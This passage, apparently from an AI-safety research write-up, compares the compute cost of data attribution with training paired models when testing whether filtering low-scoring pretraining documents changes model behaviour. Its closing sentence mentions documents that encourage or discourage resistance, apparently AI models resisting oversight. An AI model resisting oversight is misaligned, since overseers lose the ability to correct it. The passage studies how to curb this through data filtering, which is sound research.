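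That compute can be large. At the original speed of Coalson and colleagues' method, attribution for 10 billion tokens would take 1,450 GPU-hours with a 1-billion-parameter model. If developers can reuse a criterion on many corpora, the compute per corpus would be lower.

The main alternative to using attribution to check value scores is to train models with and without the low-scoring documents and compare them. The same 1,450 GPU-hours would train six models with 1 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens each, three with those documents and three without. If the developer only wants to know whether filtering the documents changes behaviour, training the six models is the better use of the compute. Attribution becomes more useful if the two groups behave the same, because the low-scoring documents may have had no effect or may have had strong effects that cancelled out. If the effects cancelled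 out, a better rubric could separate the documents that encourage resistance from those that discourage it.
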